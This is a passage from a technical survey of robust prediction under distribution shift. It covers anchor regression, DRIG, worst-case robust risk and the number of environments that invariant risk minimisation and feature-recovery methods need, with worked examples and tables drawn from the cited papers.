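Least squares has the lowest error of the three for shifts up to about 1.5, and anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ has the lowest from there to about 3.5. The causal rule, which is fully invariant, has lower error than least squares beyond a shift of 2 but is the best of the three only beyond about 3.5, even though the training data identify the causal coefficient exactly in this example.

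A rough guess of the shift's strength is enough to get most of the benefit. Suppose the test shift is 1.8. The best choice, $\gamma=3.24$, gives an error of 4.24, and $\gamma=5$ gives 4.28, compared with 4.66 for least squares and 5 for the causal rule. In this example, anchor regression also beats the causal rule for every shift smaller than $\sqrt{2\gamma+2}$, which is well beyond the $\sqrt\gamma$ for which it is optimal.

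### Shifts in a hidden cause

The causal rule is the minimax choice under unlimited interventions on the inputs, but that argument excludes interventions on the label and its hidden causes. Suppose that the anchor acts on $H$ instead of $X$ and that the equations otherwise stay the same:

$$H=A+\varepsilon_H,\qquad X=H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y .$$

If a shift $t$ replaces $A$, a rule with coefficient $b$ has the error

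$$(3-b)^2(t^2+1)+(b-1)^2+1 .$$

For the causal coefficient of 1, this is $4t^2+5$. Least squares now has a coefficient of $7/3$, and anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ has $19/7$. Their errors are the same functions of $t$ as in the table, so both are more accurate than the causal rule at every shift size. The causal rule does badly because it doesn't use the information $X$ contains about $H$, the variable that shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues find the same ranking in their example of a shift in a hidden cause, where anchor regression's error grows slowly and the causal rule does worst throughout.

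As $\gamma$ grows in this second model, the coefficient approaches 3. The residual $Y-3X$ does not contain $H$, so its variance is 5 however large the shift becomes. This rule is invariant but not causal. Its invariance depends on which variable shifts across environments, and preparing for stronger shifts in $H$ makes the predictor more vulnerable to shifts in $X$. If $X$ itself shifts by $t$ at test, the coefficient of 3 has an error of $4t^2+5$, compared with $1.78t^2+3.22$ for least squares.

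### Choosing the strength

The training data cannot show how strong future shifts will be, so $\gamma$ has to come from knowledge of the application. If the inputs, label and anchor are jointly Gaussian, anchor regression minimises a quantile of the error across values of the anchor, so $\gamma$ can be set by choosing the quantile. The 95% quantile corresponds to $\gamma=3.84$, which protects against shifts up to about twice the typical size.

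Small environments limit the available protection. Even if a rule's true mean residual is zero, its average over a finite sample usually isn't, so the penalty acts partly on sampling noise. Londschien shows that for environments with $n$ examples each, the effective value of $\gamma$ cannot exceed $n$, even if the user sets it higher. Twenty examples per environment therefore allow protection against shifts up to about 4.5 times as large as the typical training shift.

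Comparing the fits at $\gamma=0$ and at a very large $\gamma$ can show whether the choice of $\gamma$ matters. If both give the same coefficients, so does every value in between. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this anchor stability. They prove that if some rule has zero mean residual in every environment, an anchor-stable rule has the same error under shifts of any size in the directions seen. The instrument example is not anchor-stable, since its coefficient changes from 2 to 1.

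*Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions* (Székely, Sippel and colleagues, 2022) describes a climate experiment that closely matches the case of mild training shifts and strong test shifts. The task was to use a map of a simulated planet's surface temperatures to estimate how strongly carbon dioxide was heating it. Changes in sunlight also affect such maps and can distort the estimate. The researchers used sunlight as the anchor and let it vary by up to 6 watts per square metre in training and 25 at test.

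| Method | Error with normal sunlight | Error with strong changes in sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression ($\gamma=1$) | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma=100$) | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The errors are root mean squares in watts per square metre. Without protection against the shift, the error quadrupled because the rule attributed some of the extra solar warming to carbon dioxide. Anchor regression halved the error under strong solar changes but raised it by 27% when sunlight stayed normal. The conditions favoured the method because the researchers knew which influence would shift and made the training data by scaling down the temperature pattern of the strong solar changes.

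### Rare shifts and noisy anchors

The typical size of a shift is an average, so a large shift that is rare in training contributes little to it. Londschien gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of the training data, the first input shifts by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% the second input shifts by 3. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs. To cover the rare shift of 3, anchor regression needs $\gamma=10$, which also protects against shifts of 3 in the first input, even though that input never shifts by more than 1 in training. This unnecessary protection reduces accuracy in the common environments.

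Londschien's alternative averages the squared mean residuals over the worst share $\alpha$ of the data instead of all of it, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). With $\alpha=0.1$, the method covers the rare shift at $\gamma=1$. For a small enough $\alpha$, it protects against every shift in the convex hull of the training shifts and their reversals, scaled by $\sqrt\gamma$. Group DRO covers a hull of distributions, but this is a hull of shift vectors, so the user can extend it without creating impossible environments.

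Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares, treating each pickup zone as an environment. The models were trained on about six million trips from July 2019 and tested on 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones while the average error stayed similar. This held for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, although the guarantee covers only the linear case. The benefit depends on how the shifts are distributed. If they follow an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, the new method is equivalent to anchor regression with a larger $\gamma$, and its estimates vary more from sample to sample than anchor regression's.

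Another difficulty is that the anchor may be hard to measure. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, consider influences such as socioeconomic status, for which a dataset may hold only a noisy proxy. Suppose that the true anchor has variance 1 and that a share $\rho$ of the proxy's variance comes from it. Using the proxy as the anchor protects against shifts with

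$$t^2\le 1+(\gamma-1)\rho$$

instead of $t^2\le\gamma$. If half the proxy's variance is noise, setting $\gamma=5$ gives protection up to a shift of 1.7 instead of 2.2. A larger $\gamma$ would compensate, but the data don't reveal $\rho$, so the user cannot tell how much protection the model has. When the anchor has several dimensions, the noise also changes the shape of the protected set, and in general no single $\gamma$ can restore it.

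A second proxy with independent noise solves the problem. If $r$ is the residual and $W$ and $Z$ are the proxies of a one-dimensional anchor, Oberst and colleagues use the penalty

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[rW]\;\mathbb{E}[rZ]}{\mathbb{E}[WZ]} .$$

Each of the three averages is taken over products of quantities whose noise is independent, so the noise drops out and the full guarantee holds again. Both proxies must respond to every direction in which the anchor varies. For example, two questionnaires about income would give no protection against changes in smoking habits that are unrelated to income.

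### Learning from changes in variance

Anchor regression with environment labels learns only from differences in means. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that also uses differences in variance, called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It requires a reference environment, numbered 0, in which the noise terms are smallest. More precisely, no weighted sum of the noise terms may have a larger mean square there than in any other environment. With environment weights $\omega_e$ that sum to 1, the objective is

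$$\min_b\;R^0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\big(R^e(b)-R^0(b)\big).$$

With two equally weighted environments and $\gamma=5$, this amounts to a weight of $-1.5$ on the reference environment and $2.5$ on the other. These are weights of the kind that risk extrapolation uses. Here, though, the assumption about the reference environment ensures that the weighted sum is the risk under a possible distribution. Shen and colleagues prove that the solution minimises the worst-case error over all noise distributions whose mean squares and products stay within

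$$S^0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\,(S^e-S^0),$$

where $S^e$ is the matrix of these quantities in environment $e$. If the environments differ only in their means and the reference environment has no shift, DRIG and anchor regression coincide.

In one of their examples, $Y=2X+\varepsilon_Y$, and the noise terms in $X$ and $Y$ each have variance 1, with covariance 0.5. The second training environment adds a random shift to $X$ with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so its mean square is 1.25. The table gives the errors these equations imply for rules without an intercept, both when there is no test shift and when its root-mean-square size is two or four times that of the training shift.

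| Rule | Coefficient | No shift | Twice the size | Four times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference environment | 2.50 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 5.75 |
| Least squares, pooled | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 2.68 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 2.24 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 1.93 |
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.81 |
| DRIG, $\gamma=5$ | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Causal rule | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

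DRIG's advantage over anchor regression at the same $\gamma$ arises partly because the two methods scale $\gamma$ differently. There is only one input here, so anchor regression could match DRIG exactly by setting $\gamma=21$. With several inputs, there may be no value of $\gamma$ that makes them match. Two environments have only two means, so anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two directions, however many variables there are. DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the variance of every noise term changes between environments.

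Even this protection can be narrow, as the three-variable example shows. When the variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, DRIG selects the rule that would be best at $\sigma^2=10+5\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the rule approaches $\hat Y=X_2$, which risk extrapolation also selects in these environments. That rule is right if only $\sigma^2$ changes, but it fails badly if the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ reverses.

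### What the data identify

So far, the test shifts have run in directions that the training data contain. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method can do when some of them do not. They study a linear model in which only the inputs shift:

$$X_e=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^{*\top}X_e+\xi .$$

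Here $A_e$ is the unobserved shift in environment $e$, and the vector $\beta^*$ contains the causal coefficients. The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated, for example because of a hidden cause, but their joint distribution never changes. One training environment has no shift. Subtracting its average product of inputs and label from that of environment $e$ removes the effect of the noise:

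$$\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e]-\mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0]=\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]\,\beta^* .$$

The training data determine the left-hand side and also $\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^\top]$, the corresponding difference for products of the inputs. They therefore determine $\beta^*$ along every direction in which some training environment shifted, but give no information about it in directions perpendicular to all of these. If only the first of two inputs shifted, the data identify the first input's causal coefficient but not the second's.

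A single input that never shifted in training shows what this means for prediction. Suppose that $X$ has variance 1, that least squares gives a coefficient of 1, and that its error is 1. The causal coefficient could be 1, with no hidden cause at all. It could also be 0, with the whole correlation due to a hidden cause, or $-2$, with a hidden cause strong enough to mask the negative effect. All these models produce the same training data, but they react differently when $X$ shifts. If the causal coefficient is $\beta$ and the shift has size $t$, a rule with coefficient $b$ has the error

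$$(\beta-b)^2t^2+(1-b)^2+1 .$$

### The worst-case robust risk

Kostin and colleagues define the robust risk of a rule as its largest error over all permitted test shifts, given the true model. When several models are consistent with the training data, they take the largest robust risk over those models and call this the worst-case robust risk. Jalaldoust and colleagues independently developed a closely related framework based on causal graphs.

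This quantity would be infinite if the unidentified coefficients could be arbitrarily large, so the user has to supply a bound. In the single-input example, suppose that $\beta$ lies between $-2$ and 2. The worst case then has the opposite sign to $b$, which gives

$$(2+|b|)^2t^2+(1-b)^2+1 .$$

For the least-squares coefficient of 1 this is $9t^2+1$, and for the rule that ignores $X$ it is $4t^2+2$. Minimising over $b$ gives

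$$b=\frac{1-2t^2}{1+t^2}\quad\text{for } t^2<\tfrac12,\qquad b=0\quad\text{for } t^2\ge\tfrac12 .$$

The best rule relies less on $X$ as the possible shift grows, and stops using it once the shift can exceed about 0.7. Its worst-case error still rises with the shift, because the label may really depend on $X$, and the rule then leaves out that effect.

The general theorem has the same structure. Let $\gamma$ set the strength of test shifts in seen directions, whose shape a matrix $M$ describes. Let $\gamma'$ bound the squared size of shifts in the unseen directions, which are the columns of a matrix $U$. Write $\beta^S$ for the identified part of the causal coefficients and $C_{\ker}$ for the greatest possible length of the unidentified part. The worst-case robust risk of a rule $b$ is then

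$$\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\|U^\top b\|\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta^S-b)^\top M(\beta^S-b)+R^0(b).$$

The first term penalizes relying on the inputs in directions where the data do not identify the causal coefficients. The middle term penalizes departing from the causal coefficients in directions where the data do identify them. The last term is the error in the unshifted environment.

If there are no unseen shifts, so that $\gamma'=0$, the lowest achievable risk levels off as $\gamma$ grows. In the instrument example it is

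$$5-\frac{4}{\gamma+2},$$

which never exceeds the causal rule's error of 5. Unseen shifts have no such ceiling. For any rule, the first term is at least $\gamma' C_{\ker}^2$, so the risk rises at least linearly with $\gamma'$. Above a certain value of $\gamma'$, the best rule has $U^\top b=0$, meaning that it makes no use of the inputs in the unseen directions. Kostin and colleagues describe this as abstaining.

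Anchor regression and DRIG are nearly optimal when unseen shifts are very small. As $\gamma'$ grows, their risk usually rises faster than necessary, because in the unseen directions they keep the coefficients that predict best on the training data. If all the test shifts are in unseen directions, the worst-case risk of anchor regression rises at the same rate as that of pooled least squares.

The recommendation to abstain depends on wanting to guard against the worst case. If the causal coefficient in the single-input example is really 1, least squares has an error of 1 under any shift, while the rule that ignores $X$ has an error of $t^2+2$. One cannot tell from the training data whether this is the case or whether least squares will fail badly. A user who has good reason to think that $X$ causes the label and that there is no strong hidden cause should set tighter bounds than the theorem's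 single limit on the length of $\beta^*$.

### Simulations and gene expression

Kostin and colleagues first tested these predictions on simulated data with 15 inputs and seven training environments. Six had mean shifts in different directions, which left nine directions unseen. In one experiment, the test shifts stayed within the seen directions but grew stronger. The errors of anchor regression and of the rule that minimises the worst-case robust risk stayed roughly constant, while the error of least squares rose linearly with $\gamma$.

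In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the strength of the shifts in the seen directions and added shifts in two unseen ones. The error of every method now rose linearly with $\gamma'$, but much more steeply for anchor regression and least squares than for the worst-case rule. The researchers had chosen the causal coefficients in the unseen directions to be as harmful as the training data allowed. The simulations therefore confirm the theory for the worst case but do not show how much the methods would differ in a typical problem.

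The gene-expression test uses data from real interventions, in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time in a human cell line and measured the activity of hundreds of genes in each cell. Kostin and colleagues took 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells and used each as the label in a separate prediction problem. The inputs were the three genes that best predicted it.

For each problem, they ran the test as follows.

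1. Train on 10,691 untreated cells plus 20 cells in which one of the three input genes was suppressed. Repeat this for each input gene, which gives three training sets.
2. Build test sets from new cells. Some have the same gene suppressed as in training, and the others have one of the other two input genes suppressed. The share of the second kind is 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.
3. Vary the strength of the shift by first using only the cells closest to the untreated average, then adding cells further away.

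They compared their worst-case rule with least squares, anchor regression, DRIG and invariant causal prediction, using $\gamma=50$ wherever a method has that parameter. When there were no unseen shifts, anchor regression and DRIG were the most accurate, as their guarantees suggest. When the share of unseen shifts was 33% or more, both did worse than least squares, and the worst-case rule did best. Its lead grew with that share. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods increased substantially.

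The result is notable because gene activity need not follow the linear model, and because anchor regression and DRIG lost their advantage even when two thirds of the test cells had a familiar shift. Setting $\gamma=50$ may have contributed to this loss, since it prepares both methods for shifts about seven times the typical training size. The experiment also does not show how much of the worst-case rule's advantage comes from identifying the unseen directions. The rule's penalty shrinks coefficients towards zero in those directions, and the comparison did not include ridge regression, which shrinks them in all directions without using environment labels.

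## How many environments are needed, in linear and nonlinear models

Too few training environments leave some shift directions unseen, as in Kostin and colleagues' simulations. Having too few also limits invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which requires the same classifier to be optimal in every environment. With few environments, some combination of unstable features usually relates to the label in the same way in all of them, so nothing in the training data distinguishes it from a stable feature. Each additional environment that differs enough from the others rules out one such combination. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) lists "sufficient and diverse domains" as the condition that invariant prediction depends on. For linear models, theorems establish how many environments are sufficient and what makes them diverse.

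### Linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues gave the first such count for IRM, as part of their theorem for linear models. Suppose there are $d$ inputs and the representation keeps $r$ independent linear combinations of them, so that its rank is $r$. Take any candidate rule, and let $x$ be the difference between its weights and those of the true stable rule. In environment $e$, the gradient of the candidate's squared error is proportional to

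$$q_e(x)=\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,x-\mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the label. If the representation does not map $q_e(x)$ to zero, some other classifier on top of it would have a lower error in that environment. A representation of rank $r$ maps only $d-r$ independent directions to zero. If the vectors $q_e(x)$ from all the training environments span more than $d-r$ dimensions, at least one of them is not mapped to zero, and the candidate fails the IRM constraint.

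The training environments lie in linear general position of degree $r$ if this holds for every non-zero $x$ and if

$$|\mathcal{E}_{tr}|>d-r+\frac{d}{r}.$$

At least $d-r+1$ environments are needed because each contributes only one vector. The term $d/r$ comes from requiring the condition to hold for every wrong rule at once, since these rules form a $d$-dimensional family. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that with this many environments, almost every choice of the matrices $\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]$ satisfies the condition.

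The required number of environments falls as the rank of the representation rises. With nine inputs, the theorem requires more than 17 environments for a representation of rank 1 and more than nine for one of rank 3. With a 784-pixel image and a representation of rank 10, it requires more than 852.

Splitting a dataset at random does not create new environments, because the parts all follow the same distribution. Splitting it by some variable can create parts whose distributions differ, but it may also destroy the stable relation.

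The theorem gives a sufficient number of environments but does not cover what happens with fewer. That number depends on the rank of the representation, and the theorem does not predict what rank training will produce.

### The threshold for classification

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold for the number of environments needed in a simple classification model. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. Given the label, the stable features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the $d_e$ unstable features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ change between environments. The inputs are an invertible linear mixture of these features, and each environment has unlimited data.

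Consider a combination $p^\top z_e$ of the unstable features $z_e$, where the vector $p$ has length 1. Its mean is $y\,p^\top\mu_e$ and its variance is $\sigma_e^2$, so the optimal classifier gives it the weight

$$\frac{2\,p^\top\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}.$$

The combination passes as stable if this weight is the same in all $E$ training environments. That amounts to $E-1$ linear equations for the $d_e$ entries of $p$, and when the environments are different enough, the solutions form a space of dimension

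$$d_e-E+1 .$$

With a single environment, every combination passes. Each further environment removes one dimension, and with $d_e+1$ environments no combination is left.

The theorem extends this count to representations that mix stable and unstable features:

- **More environments than unstable features ($E>d_e$).** If the environments satisfy two non-degeneracy conditions, every linear representation that meets the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier uses only stable features.
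- **No more environments than unstable features ($E\le d_e$).** If the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some linear representation meets the constraint, uses unstable features and has a lower risk than the best stable predictor. IRM minimises risk among the predictors that meet its constraint, so it prefers this one.

The best stable predictor is therefore the solution of the IRM problem if and only if $E>d_e$. With three stable features, six unstable ones and nine inputs, seven environments are enough, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues' condition would require ten for a representation of rank 3.

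### A combination that passes in two environments

Suppose there are two unstable features, each with variance 1. For label $1$, their means are $(1,2)$ in the first training environment and $(2,1)$ in the second. For label $-1$, the signs are reversed. A combination passes if

$$p_1+2p_2=2p_1+p_2,$$

so $p_1=p_2$. The only solution, up to sign, is the normalised sum $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$. Its mean is $3/\sqrt2=2.12$ in both environments, and its optimal weight is 4.24 in both. A classifier that uses the sign of this sum is right 98.3% of the time. If the means reverse at test, it is right only 1.7% of the time.

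We now add one stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1, which alone gives 84.1% accuracy. The table shows how each predictor performs in both training environments, in a third environment with means $(1,1)$, and in an environment with the means of a training environment reversed.

| Predictor | Training environments | Means $(1,1)$ | Means reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
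| Sum only | 98.3% | 92.1% | 1.7% |
| Stable feature and sum | 99.0% | 95.6% | 6.8% |

IRM trained on the first two environments selects the predictor in the last row. ERM selects the same predictor, because $z_1-z_2$ carries no information about the label in the pooled data. This predictor has the same risk in both environments, so group DRO and risk extrapolation select it too. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that if the variances are equal, the means are linearly independent, and $E\le d_e$, some predictor that uses unstable features has a lower V-REx objective than the best stable predictor, however large the penalty.

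The sum still predicts well under some very strong shifts. If the means move to $(10,-7)$, their sum is still 3, so the accuracy stays at 98.3%. The two training environments differ along a single line, and shifts along that line don't change the sum. Reversing the means moves them off the line. In this example, then, the number of environments limits which directions of shift the predictor is protected against, not how strong those shifts can be.

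Adding a third environment with means $(1,1)$ rules out the sum. Its mean there is 1.41, so its optimal weight is 2.83 instead of 4.24. No other combination of the unstable features passes, because equality across all three environments requires $p_1=p_2=0$. Mixing in some of the stable feature does not help, since it adds the same amount to the mean in every environment. Only the stable feature remains, and IRM now gives up 11 to 15 points of training accuracy to protect against a reversal. The sum can fail the test without a reversal, or even a large drop in accuracy, in the third environment.

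A third environment with means $(3,0)$ would reveal nothing new, and neither would a hundred more environments on the same line as the first two. The theorem's first non-degeneracy condition excludes this case by requiring that no mean be a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. Here $(3,0)=2\times(2,1)-(1,2)$. The second condition, on the variances, fails when the environments have equal variances, but the three environments checked directly above still suffice in this example.

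Two environments are also too few when the variances differ. If the unstable features have variance 2 in the second environment, the first of these features passes on its own, because its optimal weight is 2 in both environments ($2\times1/1$ and $2\times2/2$). A method that compares error rates would reject it, since its accuracy is 84% in the first environment and 92% in the second. However, another combination has an accuracy of 94% in both environments, so it passes the test of equal error rates.

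### How demanding the threshold is

In high dimensions, a predictor that uses only unstable features can still outperform the stable ones when the number of environments is close to the threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues considered $d_c$ stable features and $d_e$ unstable features with variance $\sigma_e^2$ and randomly drawn means. They found that, with roughly $d_e-\sigma_e^2d_c$ environments or fewer, some combination of unstable features passes the invariance test and predicts better than all the stable features together. With 100 unstable features of variance 1 and ten stable ones, this is about 90 environments.

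They also trained IRM on data with three stable and six unstable features. The stable features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, while the unstable ones allowed 99.8% as long as nothing shifted. With up to six environments, IRM generally behaved like ERM and failed badly when the means reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the best stable predictor. It occasionally found the stable solution with exactly six, perhaps because only one unstable combination passes and the optimiser may miss it. The experiment matches the theory well, but only after careful tuning, because training often collapsed to the ERM solution until the researchers found a suitable penalty weight and learning rate.

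IRM's successes with two environments are consistent with the threshold. The three-variable example has one effect and Colored MNIST has one colour variable, so two environments outnumber the unstable features in both. Photographs may have hundreds of unstable features, including background, lighting and camera angle. In a conference talk on the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that having more environments than unstable features "seems unachievable in practice".

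The number of environments needed is different when they are drawn at random from a family. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) studies how many must be sampled to learn a model that does reasonably well on both seen and unseen members of the family. The number depends on the set of possible classifiers, through a quantity called the domain shattering dimension, and is finite for every set that is learnable in the standard theory. This result is useful for a hospital network that adds one more similar hospital. It is less useful for a shift much stronger than any in training, because the sampled family would have to include such shifts.

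### Fewer environments under extra structure

IRM compares only the expected label given the features across environments. Methods that also compare the distribution of the features can need far fewer environments, provided that the stable features have the same distribution in every environment.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) proposes two such methods for the Gaussian model. The first, ISR-Mean, uses class means.

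1. Compute the average input for label 1 in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which these averages do not vary from one environment to the next, using principal component analysis.
3. Project all the inputs onto these directions.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the result with ERM.

In the worked example, the averages from all three environments vary in both unstable directions, so only the stable feature remains. With two environments, the averages vary only along $z_1-z_2$, and the sum $z_1+z_2$ would again be mistaken for a stable feature. ISR-Mean therefore needs $d_e+1$ environments, as IRM does. Its advantages are that it needs no condition on the variances and that its optimisation problems have no poor local solutions where training could get stuck.

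The second method, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments, however many unstable features there are. It subtracts the covariance matrix of the inputs with label 1 in one environment from the same matrix in the other. The stable features contribute equally to both matrices and cancel out:

$$\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2=(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top,$$

where $B$ describes how the unstable features enter the inputs. Directions in which this difference is zero contain only stable features. In the version of the example where the second environment has variance 2, ISR-Cov discards both unstable features, although IRM accepts one of them.

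The method relies on the variance changing in every unstable direction. If the two variances are equal, as in the original example, the difference is zero everywhere and can't be used to identify the unstable directions. If the variance changes for only some unstable features, the method wrongly classifies the rest as stable.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows the unstable features to have a different covariance matrix in each environment. This matrix may be arbitrary except for a random component that is independent across environments. The paper proves that, even with this extra variation, IRM can accept a combination of unstable features when there are no more environments than unstable features. Each environment restricts the candidate combinations to an ellipsoid through the origin. A result from topology implies that these ellipsoids almost always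 meet in an even number of points. The origin is one of them, so there must be another, which corresponds to a combination that IRM accepts.

Their method instead looks for a projection under which the features have the same covariance within each class across environments. Each round uses a new group of environments to find the largest projection that satisfies this condition across the group. A combination of unstable features may match by coincidence in one group, but it is unlikely to match again in the next. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining unstable dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$. For 1,000 unstable features, IRM needs 1,001 environments, while this method needs about ten rounds with a few environments each, although the theorem does not specify the constants.

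| Method | Environments sufficient | Main requirement for the unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | $d_e+1$ | Means and variances satisfy the non-degeneracy conditions |
| ISR-Mean | $d_e+1$ | No mean is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1 |
| ISR for $k$ classes | $\lceil d_e/k\rceil+1$ | Each class mean shifts in its own way |
| Iterative feature matching | order of $\log d_e$ | Covariances have an independent random component |
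| ISR-Cov | 2 | Variance differs between the two environments |

The third row comes from *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023). In the two-class model, the mean for label $-1$ is the mean for label $1$ with the sign reversed, so it adds no information. If the classes shift separately, each class mean reveals another direction, so ten classes with 100 unstable features need only 11 environments. For regression, the paper's version of the method again needs $d_e+1$ environments.

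All of these classification methods discard features whose distribution within a class changes between environments, even when IRM would rightly keep them. This happens in Colored MNIST when the proportions of digits change. The methods also need to know or guess the number of stable features, which determines when to stop discarding directions.

Experiments on simulated data support these counts. In tests with five stable and five unstable features, ISR-Mean matched the best stable predictor when given more than five environments. ISR-Cov did so with only two when the variances differed between them. Chen and colleagues tested their method on three stable and 32 unstable features with 3 to 15 environments. For a given number of environments, it was more accurate than ERM, IRM and other matching methods.

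Results on photographs are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues applied their methods to features from networks already trained on the waterbird images, treating the two backgrounds as environments. For a network trained with ERM, accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and to 82.5% with ISR-Cov. For a network trained with group DRO, it was about 91% before and after. ISR-Mean's guarantee holds with two environments only if there is a single unstable dimension, which is unlikely for a network's features. The experiment also does not test a shift beyond the training groups, and neither did Sagawa and colleagues' original experiment on these images.

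### A nonlinear predictor that reverts to ERM

With nonlinear models, we can no longer determine how many environments are needed by counting dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues keep the Gaussian features but let the inputs be any invertible function of them, and place no limit on the representation. They construct a predictor that looks stable in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. In the simplest case, all unstable features have variance 1.

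1. Around each training mean $\mu_e$ and its mirror image $-\mu_e$, draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ in the space of unstable features, with $\epsilon>1$.
2. If an example's unstable features fall inside one of these balls, the representation outputs the stable features and replaces the unstable ones with zeros.
3. If they fall outside all the balls, the representation outputs every feature.
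4. The classifier on top has the weights that ERM would choose for the full set of features.

Inside the balls, the zeros remove the unstable features from the prediction, so the predictor is identical to the best stable one. Outside the balls, the predictor is identical to ERM.

Almost all the training data lie inside because of a property of high-dimensional Gaussians: nearly every example lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean. A slightly larger ball therefore contains nearly everything. The share of training examples outside is at most

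$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\big(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2\big)\Big).$$

| Unstable features, with $\epsilon=2$ | Largest possible share outside the balls |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 3.5 |
| 50 | 1 in 520 |
| 100 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 72 billion |

The IRMv1 penalty is at most of the order of

$$p_\epsilon^2\big(c_\epsilon d_e+\overline{\|\mu\|^2}\big),$$

where $c_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$ and the last term is the average squared length of the means. The first factor shrinks exponentially with the number of unstable features and soon outweighs the rest. On the few examples outside the balls, the predictor has ERM's lower risk, so its total objective can be lower than that of the best stable predictor. With 100 unstable features, a training set of 100,000 examples would probably contain no example on which the two predictors differ.

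The predictor reverts to ERM in a test environment whose mean is at least

$$(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$$

away from every $\mu_e$ and every $-\mu_e$, for some $\delta>0$. It then matches ERM on all but a share $q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}e^{-\delta^2}$ of the test examples. With ten training environments, 100 unstable features, $\epsilon=2$ and $\delta=3$, the distance is 44 and the match is at least 99.95%.

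This distance is much larger than necessary. The squared distance from a test example to a training mean is typically $d_e$ plus the squared distance between the test and training means. With 100 unstable features, examples therefore start to leave the balls when the means are about 10 apart, and at a distance of 15 about 99.9% are outside all twenty balls. If every coordinate of the means is drawn from a standard normal distribution, two environments' means are typically about 14 apart. A new environment drawn in the same way as the training ones would therefore usually be far enough away to trigger the reversion.

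If the unstable features reverse their relation to the label, the predictor can be wrong on at least $97.5\%-q$ of the test examples. This also requires that ERM's weights on the unstable features were reasonably predictive in every training environment, and that the reversed features outweigh the stable ones. The average score then lies at least two standard deviations on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

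An exact reversal of one training environment does no harm, though, because its examples fall into the balls that already surround $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, where the predictor uses only stable features. A reversal is dangerous when it also moves the means to new locations, for example to a reversed and enlarged combination of several training means.

Risk extrapolation also fails on this construction. Only the examples outside the balls can make the predictor's error rate differ between training environments, so the variance of the error rates is at most $p_\epsilon^2/4$.

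### Existence and training

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but does not show that training would find it. The construction needs a representation that switches the unstable features off inside certain balls and on everywhere else. A network that ignores those features everywhere has almost the same objective value and seems simpler. When no training example lies outside the balls, the data do not favour either one, so which one training finds depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. Rosenfeld and colleagues' training experiment covers only the linear case.

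The theorem does rule out a guarantee for unrestricted nonlinear models based on a low IRM objective alone. Toyota and Fukumizu's positive result avoids this problem by assuming that every representation that is invariant in training is also invariant in all other environments. The constructed predictor shows that a representation can come close to satisfying the training condition and still fail in other environments.

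The same argument applies beyond IRM, because any objective computed on the training distributions gives nearly the same value to two predictors that differ on one example in 270,000, as long as no single example can change that value much. A method given the stable features during training could fail in the same way if its representation could take any form. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest limiting the complexity of the representation, but they leave open whether this would be enough.

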